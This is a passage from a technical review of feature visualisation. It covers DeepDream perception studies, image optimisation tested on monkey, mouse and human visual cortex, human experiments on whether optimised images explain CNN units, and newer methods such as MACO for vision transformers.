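They analysed the ratings with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if two conditions differ as they are if the conditions don't. The researchers counted values above 3 as evidence of a difference and values below ⅓ as evidence of no difference. These are the results for seven of the scales, under the short names used in the paper:

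| Scale | Altered video against original | Altered video against psilocybin |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 28 | 3.4 |
| Patterns | 389,022 | 2.5 |
| Strange | 1,721 | 3.0 (just under) |
| Vivid | 122 | 0.44 |
| Space | 1,057 | 0.44 |
| Muddle | 6.6 | 0.39 |
| Time | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The altered video differed from the original on ten of the 17 scales. Psilocybin ratings were available for 14 of the scales, and the video clearly differed from the drug only on "intensity", where it was rated lower. If anything, the video scored higher than the drug for "patterns" and "strange". Suzuki and colleagues describe the two experiences as broadly similar, but no Bayes factor in the psilocybin comparison fell below ⅓, so the data do not establish a match on any scale. With groups of 12 and 15, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

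*Simulated visual hallucinations in virtual reality enhance cognitive flexibility* (2022) repeated the comparison between altered and original videos with 52 people. The DeepDream videos again raised ratings on the questionnaire.

In a second experiment, Suzuki and colleagues tested whether the video distorts the sense of time, as psychedelics often do. Another 22 people heard tones while watching and held down a mouse button for one, two or four seconds, depending on the pitch. The type of video had no detectable effect on how long they pressed, and the Bayes factor of 0.19 means the data were about five times as probable if the video made no difference as if it did. Strange sights of this kind were therefore not enough to disturb timing, although a more intense video might have had an effect. The researchers suggest that the distortion under psychedelics may come from wider effects of the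 drug.

Suzuki and colleagues also relate DeepDream to predictive processing, a theory in which perception combines signals from the eyes with the brain's expectations. On this theory, hallucinations occur when expectations have too much influence. DeepDream similarly imposes learned features on a scene. The choice of layer determines whether patterns or objects appear, so Suzuki and colleagues suggest that different drugs or illnesses might affect different stages of human vision. They consider DeepDream and hallucination similar in function but not in computation.

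The ratings can't test this idea. A viewer who reports a dog's face in the video is correctly describing what is on the screen, whereas under psilocybin the viewer's own brain produces the pattern. An animator could draw similar patterns by hand and perhaps get similar ratings. *Beyond the reducing valve* (2026) argues that DeepDream differs from an ordinary visual effect because its patterns come from features that a network learned to recognise objects. The patterns do come from such features, but the experiments used unaltered videos as controls, so they could not show whether this origin matters to viewers.

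### Brain recordings during DeepDream video

In *Increased Entropic Brain Dynamics during DeepDream-Induced Altered Perceptual Phenomenology*, Greco, Gallitto and colleagues (2021) used EEG, which measures voltage through electrodes on the scalp, to record brain activity while people watched a DeepDream video. Twenty volunteers watched a two-minute film clip on an ordinary monitor and, ten seconds later, a DeepDream version of it made with much the same settings as the Sussex video.

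Several studies had found that psychedelics make brain signals more irregular, so Greco and colleagues measured the signals' entropy. Their method takes five successive readings and notes their order from lowest to highest, for which there are 5! = 120 possibilities. If p_i is the share of the recording that has order i, the entropy is

H = − Σ_i p_i log p_i / log 120

The entropy is 0 for a signal that always rises, because it has only one order, and 1 for pure noise, in which all 120 possible orders are equally common. The main analysis gave more weight to larger voltage swings and repeated the calculation after averaging the readings over periods of up to 20 milliseconds.

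| Measure | During the DeepDream video | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the front of the head | Higher | 0.60 |
| Statistical complexity at the front of the head | Lower | 0.58 |
| Number of connections in the gamma band (25–45 Hz) | Higher | 0.59 |
| Entropy of the gamma-band network | Higher | 0.51 |
| Lempel–Ziv complexity | No significant difference | – |

Statistical complexity is low for both perfectly regular and perfectly random signals and higher in between. A "connection" here means that the signals at two electrodes have a consistent timing relationship. One version of Lempel–Ziv complexity, another common measure of irregularity, was almost identical for the two videos. The entropy increase was not significant at the back of the head, over the visual cortex.

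Greco and colleagues conclude that DeepDream and psychedelics produce similar brain patterns, but they had no drug group and compared their results with published ones. Every participant also saw the original clip before the DeepDream version. The researchers chose this order because the altered clip had seemed intense in a pilot, and they worried that seeing it first would affect responses to the original. The study therefore can't separate the effect of DeepDream from that of watching a second clip. DeepDream also adds a lot of fine detail, which might change the EEG even if the detail didn't look like anything recognisable.

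Even a drug group with the same rise in entropy would not establish the mechanism, because different signals can have the same entropy. For example, a signal that always rises and one that always falls both have an entropy of 0. Greco and colleagues suggest that the extra gamma-band connections reflect an overload of prediction errors, the mismatches between what the brain expects and what it receives, but their experiment did not measure these errors separately.

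### Why optimised images are a stricter test

In both video studies, the network only produced the film, so the volunteers might have reacted the same way even if its features were quite unlike the brain's. Researchers can test the features themselves by building a model that predicts a brain cell's response, using it to optimise an image, and showing that image to the same cell.

This is harder to pass than predicting responses to ordinary photographs, because many features in photographs occur together. Suppose a brain cell responds only to feature x₁, but x₁ and x₂ are equal in every photograph. One model predicts the response from x₁ and another from x₂. Both are right about every photograph, and only optimisation separates them:

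| Image, as (x₁, x₂) | First model's prediction | Second model's prediction | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimised through the first model (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Optimised through the second model (1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Gradient ascent also exploits a model's mistakes, as adversarial examples show. If a prediction depends on faint noise that the brain ignores, ascent will add that noise without raising the brain's response. Regularisers remove some of the noise beforehand, which makes the test easier to pass. A model that passes may still compute its features in different steps from the brain. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* (2023) presents such experiments as a move from correlation towards causal evidence, since the researcher uses the model to change the brain's activity, not just predict it.

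### Gradient ascent through a model of the brain

Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, ran this test on five mice, in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process visual signals. They showed each awake mouse 5,100 photographs while recording more than 2,000 neurons with a microscope. They then trained a convolutional network to predict the responses, accounting for eye movements, pupil size and running. Averaged over all the neurons, the network reached 77.8% of the maximum accuracy possible given the noise in the recordings.

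For 150 neurons per mouse, the researchers started from a random image and ran regularised gradient ascent through the model. Over the following days, they showed the mice the optimised images and recorded from the same neurons. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the real responses.

The textbook stimulus for V1 is a Gabor patch, a set of parallel stripes that fades towards its edges. Many of the optimised images instead had corners, checkerboards or curved strokes. Walker and colleagues compared them with Gabor patches, with images from a simpler linear model, and with the most exciting of 5,000 new photographs:

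| Comparison image | Neurons that responded more to the optimised image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best image for the linear model | 569 of 750 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 131 of 150 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped to match | 114 of 150 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 102 of 150 | 62 | 11 |

The first row covers all five mice and the others cover one. The advantage over Gabor patches is the clearest, and it suggests that the model had found real features missing from the textbook account. The best cropped photographs closely resembled the optimised images, so these features are also common in natural scenes. But Walker and colleagues had selected neurons that responded reliably and that both models predicted reasonably well, so the images might do worse for neurons that are harder to model.

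Different random starts led to nearly the same image, which the researchers took as a sign that these neurons have few obvious alternatives to their best stimulus. However, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) reports that a deliberate search did find different images that excite the same neuron. Random alterations of the best image produced only about 55% of the response to these alternatives, even though the altered images were closer to the best image pixel by pixel than the alternatives were. One optimised image can therefore give too narrow a view of what a neuron responds to, as it can for units in a classifier.

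In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) recorded from V4, a later visual area, in macaque monkeys. They modelled each recording site using activations from AlexNet, then synthesised images to raise the site's activity. These images raised activity at the targeted sites above the levels that natural images had produced. The researchers also tried to control groups of sites independently of one another, and described the results as unprecedented but not yet perfect.

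The "natural" images were 640 greyscale pictures of computer-generated objects on unrelated backgrounds, according to *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024), which reanalysed the recordings from three monkeys. Photographs outside this set might have produced stronger responses. The synthetic images were very different from the set, but AlexNet's features were still good enough to find images that worked.

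A better classifier is not necessarily a better model of the brain. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, report that networks once became more like primate vision as their accuracy improved, but that on three benchmarks the similarity has since levelled off or fallen as accuracy has reached or passed human levels. They suggest that the newer networks may use different visual strategies from primates.

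Researchers have also optimised images to minimise a neuron's response, as Olah and colleagues did for network units. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2025) used models of macaque V1 and V4 neurons to synthesise both the most and the least exciting images. The least exciting images are most informative for neurons that respond somewhat to almost everything.

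### Letting the neuron guide the search

Gradient ascent needs a model because nobody can run backpropagation through a living brain. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, avoided the need for gradients. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques, a late visual area with many neurons that respond to faces, bodies or places. They made the images with the kind of generator that Nguyen and colleagues had used as a learned prior, with codes of 4,096 numbers. The search went as follows:

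1. Turn 40 codes into images and show each to the monkey for a tenth of a second.
2. Count how often the neuron fires in response to each image.
3. Keep the ten codes with the strongest responses, and make 30 new ones by recombining and randomly altering the codes, favouring those with strong responses.
4. Repeat with the new set, for up to 250 generations.

A session took one to three hours. In 45 of 46 experiments, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly, with an average rise of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the monkey. Responses to a fixed set of ordinary pictures stayed level or fell slightly. Ponce and colleagues then compared the strongest response to a synthetic image with the strongest to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the response to the synthetic image was stronger in all but one of them.

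Comparing the strongest response to each set favours the set with more images, because noise has more chances to produce a high value. For one neuron, though, the researchers retested the synthetic images two days later against 2,550 natural ones, showing each image at least ten times. The late synthetic images still produced larger responses. These images showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. Among natural images, the neuron responded most to monkeys' faces and torsos.

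At another site, the images came to resemble an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown, whom the monkeys saw every day. Photographs of the worker produced slightly stronger responses at this site than the synthetic images did.

The generator limits what the search can find, but it did not determine the outcome. The same generator produced face-like shapes for some neurons in face-selective regions and straight-edged shapes for a neuron in a place-selective one. Ponce and colleagues also checked the method in V1 of a seventh monkey, where the angles of the lines in the synthetic images broadly matched the angles to which the neurons responded most when shown simple gratings. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) addressed the generator's influence by running two searches for the same neuron in parallel with different generators.

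Gradient ascent through a model of a neuron can run for thousands of steps overnight without an animal, but any errors in the model affect the resulting images. A search guided by recordings from the neuron avoids these errors, but the neuron's responses are noisy and the session is short. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) therefore evaluated the search on network units instead of neurons, which allowed far more trials.

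A successful image from Walker or Bashivan is evidence for the vision model that produced it, while one from Ponce mainly shows what the neuron responds to. Ponce and colleagues did test one link to a classifier. They chose photographs whose activations in a late layer of AlexNet were close to those of a neuron's synthetic image, and these produced stronger responses than photographs with very different activations. AlexNet's features therefore capture something about the neurons, though the researchers caution that these features may not be the best description.

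### Images optimised for the human brain

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, but functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a great many neurons. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) applied gradient ascent to a model of these measurements in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*.

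They ran film clips through Inception V3, a later relative of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, and collected activations from layers throughout the network. They reduced these to about 78,000 numbers per frame and fitted a weighted sum of them to each voxel's response to the same clips. The weighted sums act as one more layer on top of the network, so a predicted voxel response has a gradient with respect to the pixels. They optimised each image for 2,500 steps, using random transformations and Fourier coefficients as Olah and colleagues had.

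Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the part of the picture where those voxels were expected to respond. Images for face-selective areas had eyes and mouths, while those for scene-selective areas had streets and buildings. To test the method, Shinkle and Lescroart optimised images for five whole regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. They then repeated the test on a group of four people, with images based on models of four others. The table shows where a region responded significantly more to its own images than to those for other regions:

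| Region and what it mainly responds to | Person 1 | Person 2 | Group of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3, simple visual features | No | No | Yes |
| LO, objects | No | No | No |
| FFA, faces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EBA, bodies | Yes | No | Yes |
| RSC, scenes | Yes | No | No |

Shinkle and Lescroart say the images reliably activated the targeted regions, but only the face area passed all three tests. The table understates how often responses went in the expected direction. In each of the first two people, four of the five regions responded most to the images made to target them. The second group's results show that some of the features work across individuals.

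Shinkle and Lescroart used a less demanding comparison than the animal studies. They compared images for one region with images for another, whereas Walker and colleagues tested their images against the best photographs they could find. A face-selective region should respond more to a recognisable face than to a street, and an ordinary photograph of a face might have worked just as well. The experiment confirms that the model links each region to roughly the right kind of content, but not that its images are the best stimuli for those regions.

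The method can also suggest brain areas to investigate. Images generated for some voxels just behind an area that responds to places resembled upright bodies, although researchers had not previously identified a body-selective area there. Shinkle and Lescroart present this as a preliminary finding that still needs to be tested in an experiment.

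## Testing whether the images explain the network (2020 to 2024)

By 2020, researchers had used optimised images to argue that particular channels detect curves, fur or car windows, but nobody seems to have measured how much such images help people understand a channel. If an image explains a channel, someone who has studied it should be able to predict how the channel responds to a picture they haven't seen before. A group based mainly in Tübingen, Germany, tested this in a series of experiments.

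### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested channels from GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it very weakly, and had to choose which of two new photographs activates it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

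The researchers made the choice as easy as they could. They ranked 50,000 ImageNet photographs by how strongly each activated the channel, then took one of the two new photographs from the top 0.2% and the other from the very bottom. They also told participants after each choice whether they were right.

The references were either optimised images or photographs. For the optimised images, the researchers used the code and settings that Olah and colleagues had published, including the diversity term. In a third condition there were no references at all. Ten people who knew about convolutional networks took the test, on 45 channels from all nine modules:

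| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 82 ± 4% |
| Photographs | 92 ± 2% |
| None | Close to 50% |

The ± figures are two standard errors. The optimised images contain information about the channels, since people did far better with them than without. But participants made more than twice as many mistakes with optimised images as with photographs, and they were less confident and, when they were right, about 3.7 seconds slower. The photographs' advantage surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a simple baseline.

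The result varied between channels. For channel 451 in mixed4d, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with optimised images, but nine did with photographs. For channel 844 in mixed5b it was the other way round. Ten answers per channel are too few to prove much. However, the researchers noticed that the references for difficult channels tended to vary widely, which left people unsure what to compare. The diversity term may therefore make the task harder, since it can produce nine pictures with no obvious feature in common.

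Optimised images also activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once an image matched the photographs' activations. The resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful, so a readable optimised image seems to require activations well outside the normal range.

### Experts, hand-picked channels and single images

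A second experiment had 23 participants, of whom 10 were experts and 13 were not. It used 80 channels and varied the number of references:

| References shown | Optimised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 65 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |

The first row matters because articles often show a single optimised image per unit. People who saw only that image were right about two times in three. Extra images helped in both conditions, but extra photographs helped more.

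Experts did no better than other people, so viewers' lack of training is less likely to be the only reason the optimised images did badly. But few of the participants can have spent months studying such images, as the Circuits researchers had.

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had also warned in 2015 that the units shown in published images might be exceptions. In their first experiment, Borowski and colleagues therefore included nine hand-picked channels that looked easy to interpret, most of them from the appendix to *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen channels, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two kinds of reference. Hand-picking probably helps a little, but photographs were still more useful than optimised images even for the hand-picked channels, so the main result holds.

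### Causes and correlates

One objection to these experiments is that they favour photographs. The correct answer was always a photograph from the same end of the same ranking as the reference photographs. If all nine references show beaches, a participant can pick the new beach scene without knowing whether the channel responds to sand, water or sky.

Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because these methods are meant to explain how networks respond to them. That is reasonable, but a test that people can pass by matching scenes doesn't show whether they have identified the feature. Optimisation is supposed to be good at identifying the feature. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations".

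Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and used a program to try a plain square, 90 pixels wide (about 16% of the picture), in every position on it. They kept two copies, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where it left the activation highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the channel more.

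Matching scenes doesn't help here, because both copies show the same scene. In a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, for example, the square might hide the dog in one copy and the ball in the other. Someone who knows that the channel responds to dogs will choose the copy that shows the dog, but someone who knows only that dogs and balls appear together can't tell which to choose.

Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, each saw a different kind of reference. One group saw five photographs and four optimised images, because Olah and colleagues had recommended using both. Another saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the region that affected the channel most.

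| References, or rule for choosing | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 68 ± 4% |
| Photographs, mixture or blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Rule: choose the copy in which the main object is more visible | 63 ± 1% |
| Rule: choose the copy in which the square hides less contrast | 63% |

The figure for optimised images is from the paper's abstract; the results section gives 67%. With either figure, their small lead over the other references was not significant. Every type of reference improved accuracy compared with having none, but people could have reached most of that accuracy by following a simple rule without references. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

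This seriously weakens the claim about causes, at least as a reason to prefer optimised images. Gradient ascent does add only what raises the activation. But if that helped people understand causes better, the group with optimised images should have been clearly ahead on a task about causes, and it wasn't.

However, the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect a modest advantage. Even the blurred photographs, which pointed directly at the important region, didn't help more than ordinary ones, which suggests that the task limited the scores. A square of fixed size can't neatly cover features of every shape, and in some trials the two copies differed little in activation. People tended to do better when the difference was larger. The researchers also placed the squares according to activation, without looking for photographs of objects that usually appear together. Trials with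 a dog-and-ball problem may therefore have been rare, and only those trials would give optimised images the advantage that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

Both experiments also left out pictures that are not photographs, such as the drawn curves in the Circuits work. An optimised image might be a better guide than dataset examples to what a unit does with such unfamiliar pictures, but neither experiment tested this.

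### Larger and newer networks

All these results came from GoogLeNet, a design from 2014. There were two reasons to hope newer networks would be easier to understand. Larger networks have more units, so each unit might represent fewer features. Networks trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they might use features people would recognise.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs for nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million pictures. The researchers tested 767 randomly chosen units and collected more than 130,000 responses online, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

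With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Neither more weights nor more training data made the units easier to understand, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. How easy units were to understand varied much more within a network than between networks. The researchers tried to predict which units would be easy, but neither responding in one small area of the picture nor being rarely active made a reliable difference.

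Optimised images were less helpful than photographs for all seven networks on which the researchers tried both. They did not test optimised images for the two transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. Engstrom and colleagues had judged by eye that adversarially trained networks produce more recognisable images, and the experiment supports this. People did significantly better with optimised images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from an ordinary ResNet-50, or from any other network except GoogLeNet, but photographs were still far more helpful.

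GoogLeNet's good result with optimised images may be due as much to the method as to the network, because most of the settings for making these images had been tuned on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but they couldn't revisit every choice.

They then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks, an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained, like CLIP, on pictures with captions. The references stayed the same, but the new photographs came from less extreme parts of the ranking. In the first harder version, the strongly activating photograph was at the 99th percentile, so only about one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more. Accuracy dropped almost to chance when the references were optimised images. It also dropped sharply when the references were photographs, and kept falling as the new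 photographs became less extreme.

This limits what the original 82% and 92% can show. They measure how well people recognise a unit's most extreme responses, but weak responses can be far more common, as they were for the curve detector. Top photographs have the same limitation as optimised images, since both come from one end of the unit's range of responses.

The harder task may have been unfair, because a unit could respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single smooth hump, with no separate group of strong responses. This is some reassurance, but a polysemantic unit could also produce a smooth hump if its responses to different things overlap in strength.

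### Comparing photographs and optimised images layer by layer

The experiments with people can't show why optimised images are less helpful. Viewers might find them strange, or the images might activate the network in an unusual way. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated the second possibility without human participants.

They used GoogLeNet's class outputs, because there is no doubt about what each of those should respond to. An optimised image for "tabby cat" should contain features of tabby cats. If it does, it should activate many of the same units on its way through the network as photographs of tabby cats do. For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues compared three kinds of pairs:

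- two photographs of the same class, with an average correlation of r_same
- two photographs of different classes, with an average correlation of r_diff
- a photograph and an optimised image for its class, with an average correlation of r_vis

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which takes all the activations in a layer and compares their order from lowest to highest. It ignores their size, so an optimised image doesn't get a low score just for activating every unit ten times as strongly. The three averages can be combined into a single score:

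s = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means the optimised image is as similar to photographs of its class as those photographs are to one another. A score of 0 means it is no more similar to them than photographs of unrelated things are. For example, if r_same is 0.5, r_diff is 0.2 and r_vis is 0.23, the score is 0.03/0.3 = 0.1.

Comparing every pair of photographs would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the researchers chose ten classes at random, made ten optimised images for each and compared a sample of the pairs. The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where a cat photograph and an optimised cat image were no more similar than a cat photograph and a picture of a pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result.

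The score was low in the middle layers, where Olah and colleagues had described units that respond to patterns and parts of objects. It was also low in the earliest layers, but that might not matter much, since two pictures can show the same animal with different edges and colours. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these optimised images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

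After a reviewer asked whether any unfamiliar picture would get the same result, the researchers repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one containing only objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these collections were still much more similar to one another than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of subject or source is therefore not enough to explain the low scores.

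There is strong evidence that these images reach a high class score through different activations inside the network than photographs do. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from which features are active and how much from where they are active. The comparison is made position by position, and optimised images often repeat an object's parts across the picture, whereas photographs tend to have one object near the middle. Two pictures with the same features in different places can therefore have a low correlation. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would separate the two explanations.

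The test also covers only class outputs in one network, so it doesn't directly address channels in the middle, such as the curve detectors, for which researchers had other evidence. A high score also wouldn't prove that an image is a good explanation. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. An optimised image of a realistic cow on grass would pass the test, but a viewer might still conclude that the unit detects cows. Photographs from the dataset pass automatically, and they can mislead in the same way.

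### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether better optimisation could ever solve the problem. Suppose the method works perfectly and finds the images that activate a unit most and least, along with their activations, f_max and f_min. They asked whether this is enough to predict the unit's activation f(x) for any other image x.

Without looking at the images at all, one can always guess the midpoint between f_min and f_max. That guess is never wrong by more than half the range. According to their theorem, no way of reading the two images can guarantee anything better for neural networks in general. For any unit and any method of prediction, there is a unit with the same two extreme images and the same extreme activations for which the largest error is at least

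(f_max − f_min) / 2

Two units with a single input pixel x, which can range from 0 to 1, show how this happens. The first is ReLU(2x − 1) and the second is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x):

| x | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A search for extremes can return x = 0 as the minimum and x = 1 as the maximum for both units. But at x = 0.5, one unit is at its lowest activation and the other is at its highest. Someone who has only the extremes must predict the same activation for both units at that point, so the prediction will be off by at least 0.5 for one of them. They also can't tell whether the activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range.

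Knowing more about the unit in advance helps surprisingly little:

| Known about the unit in advance | Do the extremes allow reliable prediction? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a neural network | No |
| Its activation never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No |
| It is a weighted sum of two or more inputs, plus a constant | No |
| Its activation can change only at a limited rate | Only whether it is nearer the top or the bottom, and only if the limit is low |
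| It is a multiple of one input, plus a constant | Yes |
| It never changes | Yes |

The third row concerns weighted sums, which are about as simple as a unit can be, yet two of them can share a maximum and a minimum and still respond differently to other inputs. For example, if pixels x₁ and x₂ are both between 0 and 1, the units x₁ and 1 − x₂ can each have their maximum at (1, 0) and their minimum at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser can change this. With the fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used in 2009, the best image for a first-layer unit is proportional to its weights, so these two units would have different images.

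The theorem is a worst-case result, proving that misleading pairs of units exist but not that training often produces them. Borowski and colleagues found that people can use optimised images to predict a channel's strongest responses. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only rules out a guarantee that such predictions will be right, because people's guesses may happen to suit the units that training produces. Nobody knows how often trained units would mislead a viewer, and Geirhos and colleagues leave that as an open problem.

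Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorem also applies to sets of top dataset examples, because two units can have the same top five or ten photographs and still respond differently to others that are almost the same.

If simple functions are easier to predict from their extremes, simpler units should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units from the 2023 experiment. They started gradient ascent from photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction from step to step. Units whose gradient turned less at the start tended to have higher scores in the human test, with a correlation of −0.36 between turning and score. But the straightness of the whole path had almost no correlation with the scores. The researchers call the evidence preliminary.

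They also showed that someone with access to a model can alter it so that its visualisations no longer match its behaviour.

Geirhos and colleagues still call feature visualisation a useful tool. They recommend it for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it, and always together with other methods, such as dataset examples. The work on the Activation Atlas took this approach, using optimised images to suggest hypotheses and pasted objects to test them.

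## Diffusion models, sparse features and transformers (2023 to 2026)

Olah and colleagues had tuned their method, which combined Fourier coefficients with random transformations, on GoogLeNet, a network with 6.8 million weights. By 2023 many vision models were more than ten times as large, and some of the most widely used were transformers. On these networks the method often produced images filled with fine, repetitive patterns. Researchers added new constraints on the image, and some also switched from amplifying single units to amplifying features found by a second network.

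### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token can take in information from all the others, so even an early layer can combine opposite corners of the picture. ViT-B/16, a common version with about 86 million weights, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel-square image becomes 196 patches. Its layers have no sliding filters, but the same position in every token's list can serve as a channel, and activation maximisation works on it as usual.

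*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* applies the same Fourier-based method to ViT-B/16 and three convolutional networks, with 1,000 steps per image. All four networks produced red and black spots for "ladybug" and orange and black wings for "monarch butterfly". The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries, which the paper attributes to the way tokens exchange information across the whole picture. Channels in the transformer's first two layers produced fine dots, lines and stripes, and by the fifth layer the patterns were larger and more complex.

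The method itself may be another cause. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used Olah's recipe to make ten images for each of a transformer's 1,000 classes, then averaged the images' frequency spectra. The images had far more energy in fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Fel and colleagues did not see this with the older networks LeNet and VGG. They suspect that the recipe only slows the growth of fine waves, and that in a very deep network they eventually appear anyway.

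### Fixing the strength of every wave

Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), stops fine waves from growing at all. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. Its Fourier coefficient can be written as

c = r e^{iφ}

where r is the magnitude and φ the phase. MACO fixes every r at its average over ImageNet photographs and optimises only the phases.

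Changing only the phases can change a picture a great deal. For example, the four-pixel rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, −½), measured relative to mid-grey, both consist of waves of magnitude 1, but the first shows a single bright pixel and the second a bright band ending in a dark pixel. Fel and colleagues cite experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

In each of 256 rounds, MACO does the following:

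1. Combine the fixed magnitudes with the current phases to get an image.
2. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel.
3. Crop a random part, on average a quarter of the image, and resize it.
4. Measure the unit's activation and change the phases to raise it.

Fixing the magnitudes also fixes the picture's total contrast. If one area becomes plain, others need more contrast, so it is hard to show a single object on an empty background. MACO therefore averages the size of each pixel's gradient over the run and makes areas with small averages transparent.

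Fel and colleagues compared 500 class images per method on two transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and on a deep convolutional network, ResNetV2. Each cell gives MACO's result first and that of Olah's recipe second:

| Measure | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from photographs of the class (lower is better) | 1,473 / 1,815 | 1,097 / 1,817 | 1,248 / 1,837 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | 231 / 250 | 242 / 258 | 313 / 318 |
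| Images that VGG16 labels correctly | 64% / 30% | 50% / 30% | 90% / 20% |

MACO did better on every measure, though only slightly on the Fréchet distance. Six other classifiers correctly labelled 48% to 97% of its images, compared with 20% to 64% of those made with the older method.

The random crops may contribute more to MACO's results than the fixed magnitudes do. In a separate test on FlexiViT, MACO's Fréchet distance was 211. Removing the transparency made almost no difference, but removing the crops as well raised the distance to 299, and removing the noise too raised it to 325. Olah's recipe without any transformations scored 313, so the fixed magnitudes alone did no better on this measure, though they did slightly better on the distance from photographs. The crops may also have a drawback, since they favour pictures in which every part activates the unit, which encourages repetition.

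MACO takes only one average strength per wave from photographs, so if a picture contains a dog's face, the face must come from the network. However, Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need to depart from natural frequencies to reveal some features, including ones the network should not be using. If a unit responds to unusually strong fine stripes, for example, MACO could never produce them.

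### Matching the activations of real photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, optimise an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximising activations. For a class, the reference photographs are 50 random training images. For a unit inside the network, the references are the patches of photographs that activate it most.

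The comparison works channel by channel. Suppose a channel for eyes has activations of 6, 5, 7 and 4 at four positions in the generated image, and 0, 8, 0 and 7 in a photograph of one face. VITAL sorts both lists and pairs them by rank:

| Position in the generated image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current activation | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Target | 7 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

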